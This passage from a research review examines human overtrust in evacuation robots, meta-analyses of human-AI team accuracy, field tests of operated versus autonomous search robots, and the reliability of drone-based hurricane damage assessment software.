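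*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely more on a faulty robot when they feel they are in danger, perhaps because they can pass some of the responsibility to it. If so, computer simulations would underestimate the problem for rescue work. But the 2016 volunteers knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more willing to follow the robot's directions. Comparing the robot with a person or an ordinary sign pointing to the same exit would help separate these explanations.

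Physical tests are rare because a fake emergency has to be convincing without putting anyone at risk. Wagner says that attempts to confirm simulation findings with real robots had mixed results. In the only other human test of a physical evacuation robot that Wagner knew of, about 12% of the evacuees followed it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) studied 14 people in a physical evacuation, but aimed to predict how people move. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) treats the tendency to overtrust evacuation robots as definitely established, while acknowledging that many factors remain unexplored. That conclusion seems too strong given how much the results vary. The 2016 study shows that people can follow a faulty robot into trouble, but it doesn't show how often they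 would.

People's own accounts may not show how much they rely on a robot's warning. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on a military moral dilemma, no participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. However, moral advice is different from a hazard warning, and Wagner found that evacuees' movements often contradicted what they said about their behaviour.

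According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the 2016 researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. Perfection is unrealistic, and a robot can only report the faults it detects. The faulty camera in the protective-gear game was an easier case because another sensor could reveal the error.

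### When the AI is better on its own

There is much more research on AI advice in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so a value of −0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation lower.

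| Which was better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The AI | −0.54 |
| The person | +0.46 |
| All experiments | −0.23 |

When the AI was the better judge, the combination of a person and the AI usually did worse than the AI alone. In the same experiments, the combination still scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than people working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was worse than the AI alone because they overruled it in the wrong cases.

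A formula that weights the human and AI estimates can nevertheless be more accurate than either alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. The losses seem to arise when a person sees the AI's answer and must decide how to use it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

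Newer experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search the literature and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself. The agents may have made mistakes in reading the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, the agreement between largely separate sets of experiments is reassuring.

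Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. For example, a rescue team might let the robot judge gas levels and the firefighter judge whether the floor will hold. However, the researchers call this result exploratory, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work.

### How closely these tasks resemble a rescue

The tasks in the 2024 analysis include classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Some participants were doctors, but many were students or online workers. Deciding whether a room is safe is most like the tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On those tasks, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). The Croatian drone searches had a similar result, with rescuers who saw the software's marks finding more people than unaided rescuers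 but fewer than the software alone.

In other ways, rescue could suit human-robot combinations better, because a firefighter on the spot may notice cues that the robot lacks. Overall accuracy also treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. A rescuer who wrongly overruled ten correct "safe" verdicts but caught one deadly leak that the robot had missed would score poorly on most of the measures in these experiments.

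On the other hand, a rescuer has less time to think than most participants did and may be exhausted. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a person who can overrule an accurate robot will do better than the robot alone, although the figure of −0.54 can't be applied directly to a rescue.

### Feedback, and judging before the robot does

The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations or of showing the AI's confidence, which seems to conflict with the protective-gear experiments. One possible reason is that players in the game found out at each building whether the robot had been right. This feedback let them learn how useful its explanations were, which most participants in the wider literature could not do.

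Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether feedback mattered. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. When people received both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to beat the better of the two partners (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, combinations did clearly worse (g = −0.31). Feedback made no apparent difference in experiments without explanations.

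The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The AutoAnalysis results also link explanations to better performance than people achieved alone, but they do not show that explanations helped people outperform the AI.

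In the military-college experiment, students who heard only the robot's verdict discovered each mistake as soon as they went in, but they still followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They knew that the robot made mistakes but could not tell when. Rescuers would often receive less feedback than the students did, because a crew that avoids a room after a warning may never learn whether it was dangerous. Training exercises with planted hazards could provide that feedback.

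Another possible safeguard is to have the person judge first. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues included this step in a simulation of drone warfare (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). In one experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one was marked. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it.

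The robot was guessing, but people changed their answer 58% of the time when it disagreed with them. Their first answers were right 72% of the time overall, while their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. If their first answers were equally accurate in those trials, they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They could therefore still partly tell which answers were wrong, but they relied far too much on the robot.

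The participants had no way to find this out, since nobody learned whether any answer was right. The robot described itself as fallible but programmed to process images, so deferring to it when unsure was not unreasonable. Judging first was not enough to prevent excessive reliance on the robot, but Holbrook and colleagues had no group that heard the robot before answering, so they could not tell whether judging first reduced its influence.

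A first judgement is still useful if someone records it, because a team can combine it with the robot's estimate by a fixed rule or use it to decide which rooms to check again. In this experiment, keeping everyone's first answer would have been much better than letting them reconsider.

Of these aids, confidence statements have the strongest evidence of improving decisions, because the same students decided better with them than without them. That evidence applies only when the robot's confidence falls as its errors become more likely. Reports of sensor readings also helped if they included the reading that could reveal the error. Feedback looks promising, particularly alongside explanations, but its effect has not been tested. When the robot learned a person's values, trust rose but performance did not measurably improve. The robot's apologies did little even to improve trust.

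## Field missions and real disasters

Most of the experiments on warnings used games or simulations. Field missions use real robots, which get stuck, fall over and lose their radio links. However, researchers usually record whether a mission succeeded, not how the robot or the operator assessed each hazard, so the results mostly show how well people and robots work together.

### Searching with and without an operator

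*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* reports the closest thing to a controlled field test. Robinson and colleagues modelled their missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA had teams of robots search tunnels, caves and underground buildings for hidden objects.

Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, where the team found 16 of 44 objects. The operators controlled the robots manually for less than 4% of the time, which suggested that the robots might not need operators. The researchers checked this in an experiment, running the other 12 missions at a test site in Brisbane.

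Each of these missions lasted 30 minutes and used three or four ground robots, some with tracks and some with four legs. The researchers hid 16 objects on the course, and the team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 m. Two operators, each with experience of about 100 runs, first searched a course with full control over the robots and then watched the robots explore the same course by themselves.

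| Missions | Objects found with an operator, out of 16 | Objects found by robots exploring alone, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

The paper gives totals of 90 out of 96 with an operator and 81 without. The results for the robots alone add up to 79, so the published 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out.

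Most of the gap comes from missions 5 and 6, where the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow passage. The robots exploring alone got stuck there, while the operator got them past it. Excluding that pair, the robots scored 76 out of 80 with an operator and 72 alone. All three pairs with different scores favour the operator, but if operators made no difference, three such pairs would still all favour the same side a quarter of the time.

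In both conditions, an operator checked every detection before submitting it, so the robots had some human help even in the second. Their detectors worked less reliably in unfamiliar places, so the team had set them to accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer objects. The scores therefore don't show how precise the detectors were, or how the robots would have done without the operator's checks. In the final of DARPA's competition, teams could submit only 45 reports for 40 objects, so a robot that reported everything it detected would soon have run out of reports.

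The operators always directed the robots first, so they had already searched the course when they checked the finds of the robots exploring alone. This may partly explain why they took an average of only 31 seconds to submit a find after reviewing it, compared with 1 minute 41 seconds when they were also directing the robots. However, when the robots explored alone, the operators were not allowed to correct a wrong name or position. This rule kept the comparison focused on exploration, but it may have lowered the robots' score.

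There were two safety events with an operator and three without. With an operator, one robot fell into a ditch, and a safety observer stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. Without one, a robot fell over, another caught on some equipment and a third pulled on temporary fencing. The paper describes the difference as a 34% reduction in stops per hour of robot time, but two and three is the most even split possible for five events, so it is no evidence that the operators made the missions safer.

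### Dangers the robots did not recognise

After each run, the operators talked about what had gone wrong. One had watched a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area and thought steering it away might have prevented a fall. An operator also described gaps between big rocks where a robot could catch a foot. The robot's picture of the ground was too coarse to show this danger, but the operator knew about it from experience.

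An operator thought that a four-legged robot would almost certainly have fallen if it had entered a playground on the course. The robot went elsewhere, which the operator attributed to luck. A robot that avoids a hazard by chance looks the same in the mission's results as one that has recognised it.

Operators can also create danger. In an earlier cave run, they took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' software, then caused the robots to roll over, damaging them. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. This fits the simulation in which novices stepped in too early, although the cave operators were experts.

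These accounts give useful examples of what a person may know that a robot does not, but they come from only two people, who were often describing what would have happened if they had acted differently, and nobody tested whether they were right. One of them said they would not know enough to protect a robot in unfamiliar places and wanted the robot to show which areas might be dangerous. After watching the robots explore alone, the operators trusted them more and expected to intervene less.

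The missions therefore measure joint performance, and they suggest that an expert operator helps most when a robot gets stuck. They do not measure the accuracy of hazard estimates, because the hidden objects were harmless and nobody recorded the robot's and the operator's estimates of the danger in each place before a robot entered it. A future experiment could stop the robot at each obstacle, get separate estimates of the probability of a fall from the software and the operator, and then have the robot try to cross.

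### Robots that leave the assessment to people

Many robots in service do not estimate danger. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe run by KHG, which the German nuclear industry set up to respond to accidents. KHG's robots have no AI or autonomous capabilities. An operator drives them by remote control from a truck with filtered air, at a safe distance from the accident.

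The researchers took part as trainee operators. In the main mission, they drove a robot up to a mock-up of a contaminated room, opened the door with a wire loop, and used the robot's arm to put a dummy radioactive source, about the size of an AA battery, into a shielded container. A second, smaller robot followed the first to give the operator an outside view.

The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed help from a person standing near the robot, who guided them as they drove it out. In a real accident, radiation might prevent anyone from standing there. The trainees had to deal with narrow camera views, changing light and unsteady picture quality while controlling the robot and its arm. Chiou and colleagues conclude that these demands on the operator's attention reduced performance the most.

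KHG's first priority was robots that work reliably around the clock. It also wanted them to be modular, simple and easy to learn, and was wary of AI that nobody had thoroughly evaluated. Measuring radiation is one of KHG's main tasks, but Chiou and colleagues report no specific requests about the robots' measurements, such as how accurate they should be or how the robot should display them. Presumably reliability matters for sensors too, and an already overloaded operator needs readings that are easy to understand, but the exercise didn't test this. It also didn't test how well operators could assess an unknown hazard, because they were looking for an object they had been told about.

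The researchers recommend letting the operator and the robot's software pass control back and forth. For example, the robot could drive itself through a safe area while the operator studies the surroundings, and the operator could take over for delicate movements. Professional operators at KHG told them that responders wanted this kind of gradual change. Sharing control would reduce the work of driving, but someone would still have to interpret the readings.

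Recent accounts from American fire services also focus on keeping people out of danger. According to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), a fire-service magazine article, the Los Angeles City Fire Department thinks its robots are most valuable for removing crews from exposures they might not survive. In a second article of the same title in that magazine, Baker (2026) mentions robots that spray water, clear debris and move through hazardous environments.

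A remotely controlled machine can do all of this while its operator and the commander judge the danger. A robot that sprays water under a weakened roof protects the crew even if it cannot detect the weakness. These accounts are good evidence that fire departments value robots for replacing people in dangerous places, but not that the robots assess the hazards themselves.

### Automated damage assessment at two hurricanes

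Drone surveys after hurricanes provide a clearer example of software that makes its own assessment. Drone teams photograph the affected area, and mapping software stitches the photographs into one large image. A damage-assessment program then takes each building's outline from an existing map and puts the building into one of five categories: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or unclassified. "Unclassified" is mainly for outlines with no obvious building.

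Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe a system that assesses building damage from drone images, the first of its kind that emergency managers used in a disaster. They trained it on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others, which is a good way to check whether it works in a new disaster.

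The system's macro F1 score was 0.554. F1 combines a category's precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average over all five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A system with 55% precision and recall in every category would score about the same. Random guessing scored 0.175, so the system was much better than chance but still made many errors. It was scored against labels that people had given to the same images, not against inspections on the ground.

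In 2024, the researchers used the system during the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. It processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and people checked its output before passing it on. Nobody has published its accuracy at these hurricanes. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) say in *Challenges and Research Directions* that their analysis of the two responses is not a study of accuracy.

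The researchers found that the system's answers changed easily. At Dekle Beach, where Hurricane Helene had struck, the drone team reduced the resolution of its image to send it over a poor connection. Each pixel then covered about 25 cm of ground, compared with 2 to 5 cm in typical drone images. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and did not distribute them. When they later received the full-resolution image, the system gave 82.6% of the buildings a different label.

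The position of the building outlines also mattered. If an outline is a few metres off, the software may assess part of a garden or road instead of a roof. When the researchers corrected the outlines in the full-resolution image, 39.1% of the labels changed. That percentage matches 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected, so it comes from one small place and could be very different elsewhere. It measures how often the labels changed, not how often they became wrong, although *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* describes it as a loss of performance.

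The total of 415 buildings appears to include those whose labels the researchers withheld, so it overstates how many assessments reached emergency managers. The managers also didn't benefit much from the software's speed, because the images generally took about a day to reach the researchers. During Helene, someone carried one image to the managers by hand, and the software could not process it until after the drone teams had left.

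The people who will use these systems showed little interest in how accurate they are. Researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about evaluating the model. They cared more about whether its output would fit into their existing work. This is understandable, since an assessment that nobody can open is useless, but it means someone else has to check for errors.

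### A larger exercise with little damage

A newer version of the system, now called CLARKE, was used in a large training exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report that it assessed 320 buildings in images from nine drone missions, with a micro F1 score of 0.834. They conclude that CLARKE's building assessment is mature.

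That score is much less impressive than it looks, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label, so the system was right about roughly 267 buildings. If the other 289 buildings all belonged in the "no damage" category, a program that always answered "no damage" would have scored 0.90. The exercise cannot show how well CLARKE recognises serious damage, and the researchers say that exercises are weak tests of this.

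The exercise was more useful for revealing false alarms. CLARKE also assesses roads, and it marked 35.3% of their length as damaged when the researchers expected about 5%. Even if it had found every damaged stretch, only about a seventh of the length it marked would have been damaged. A rescue team that relied on this map might make long detours around undamaged roads. The researchers concluded that the road assessment was not ready for use.

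Misplaced road lines seem to have caused most of these errors by making the software examine the ground next to the road. Shadows and dark asphalt also misled it. Drone teams can reduce shadows by flying around midday or under cloud, but after a real disaster they may not be able to wait for those conditions.

A data manager with expertise in machine learning checks CLARKE's output before emergency managers see it. This check matters because the emergency managers usually have no contact with the drone team or the data manager and expect the results to be correct. Running the software on the drone team's own computer would avoid the upload, which took around an hour in the exercise, compared with about 3.5 minutes for the assessment. But it would make it harder for an expert to check every result. The researchers want the software to run in the field, but they call human oversight critical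 and hope CLARKE will eventually be able to flag unfamiliar situations itself.

### When people disagree about the damage

The labels people give to images are also uncertain. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared the labels for drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings, taken after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The people labelling the satellite images did not see the drone images or their labels.

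Drone and satellite damage labels differed for 32% of the buildings when the researchers used the satellite image closest in time to the drone image. Many buildings had several satellite images, and 29% still had different labels when the researchers picked the image whose label best matched the drone label. When the labels differed, the satellite label usually showed less damage. Among buildings with a drone label of major damage, more than twice as many had a satellite label of no or minor damage as had one of major damage.

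If a building did not change between the two images but its two labels differ, at least one label must be wrong. With 32% disagreement, the error rates of the two sources must add up to at least 32%, so the worse source must be wrong about at least 16% of the buildings. Satellite images seem likely to be the worse source because they show less detail. However, the researchers had no ground inspections to show which label was correct, and both may be wrong for some buildings.

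In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied how much these labels change when other people check them. The first labellers were mostly high-school students, who typically spent about two seconds on each building outline. One reviewer checked their work, and a committee then discussed and corrected the labels. The table combines results from both studies.

| Labels compared for the same building | Share that differed |
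|---|---|
| Drone image and closest satellite image | 32% |
| Two satellite images | 7% |
| Drone image, before and after the committee's review | 7% |
| Image from a crewed aircraft, before and after the committee's review | 14% |
| Satellite image, before and after the committee's review | 21% |

The committee's labels may be wrong, so the last three rows show disagreement rather than error. These rows also show little about how accurately trained rescuers would judge the same images. Researchers train and test the software on similar labels, so a slightly higher score may only mean that a program reproduces more of the labellers' mistakes.

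Most of the aircraft and satellite labels that the committee changed were ones the single reviewer had left alone. The reviewers' main mistake was apparently accepting labels they should have questioned. One person checking a program's output before it goes to emergency managers could make the same mistake, but the studies of the hurricane responses did not measure this.

### Why damage is not the same as danger

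Rescuers could not tell whether a building is safe to enter even from a correct damage label, because the label covers only what is visible from above. A house with an intact roof may be full of gas, and missing roof tiles may pose little danger to someone inside. Manzini and colleagues point out that damage from flooding or a storm surge may not be fully visible from overhead.

The damage categories also mix different problems. A house with a partly collapsed wall is classed as "major damage", and so is a house surrounded by signs of flooding, even if its structure is sound. A rescuer would want to know which problem a house has, because the first house might collapse on them, while the second might be safe once they cross the water.

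Overestimating damage can also cause harm. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 US National Academies study of the aftermath of Hurricane Laura in Louisiana. Agencies there had used drone images in place of ground inspections, and people mislabelled the damage. As a result, repairable houses were demolished, and the agencies decided not to use virtual inspections in future.

Manzini and colleagues found only two studies that compared automated damage labels with inspections on the ground. The larger study reduced the labels for 830 buildings to damaged or undamaged. The software's average precision, which summarises precision across different thresholds and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' categories. This suggests that such software can help decide which buildings to inspect first. It does not show that rescuers can safely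 enter the buildings it labels undamaged, because the inspectors graded damage, not the risk to someone going inside.
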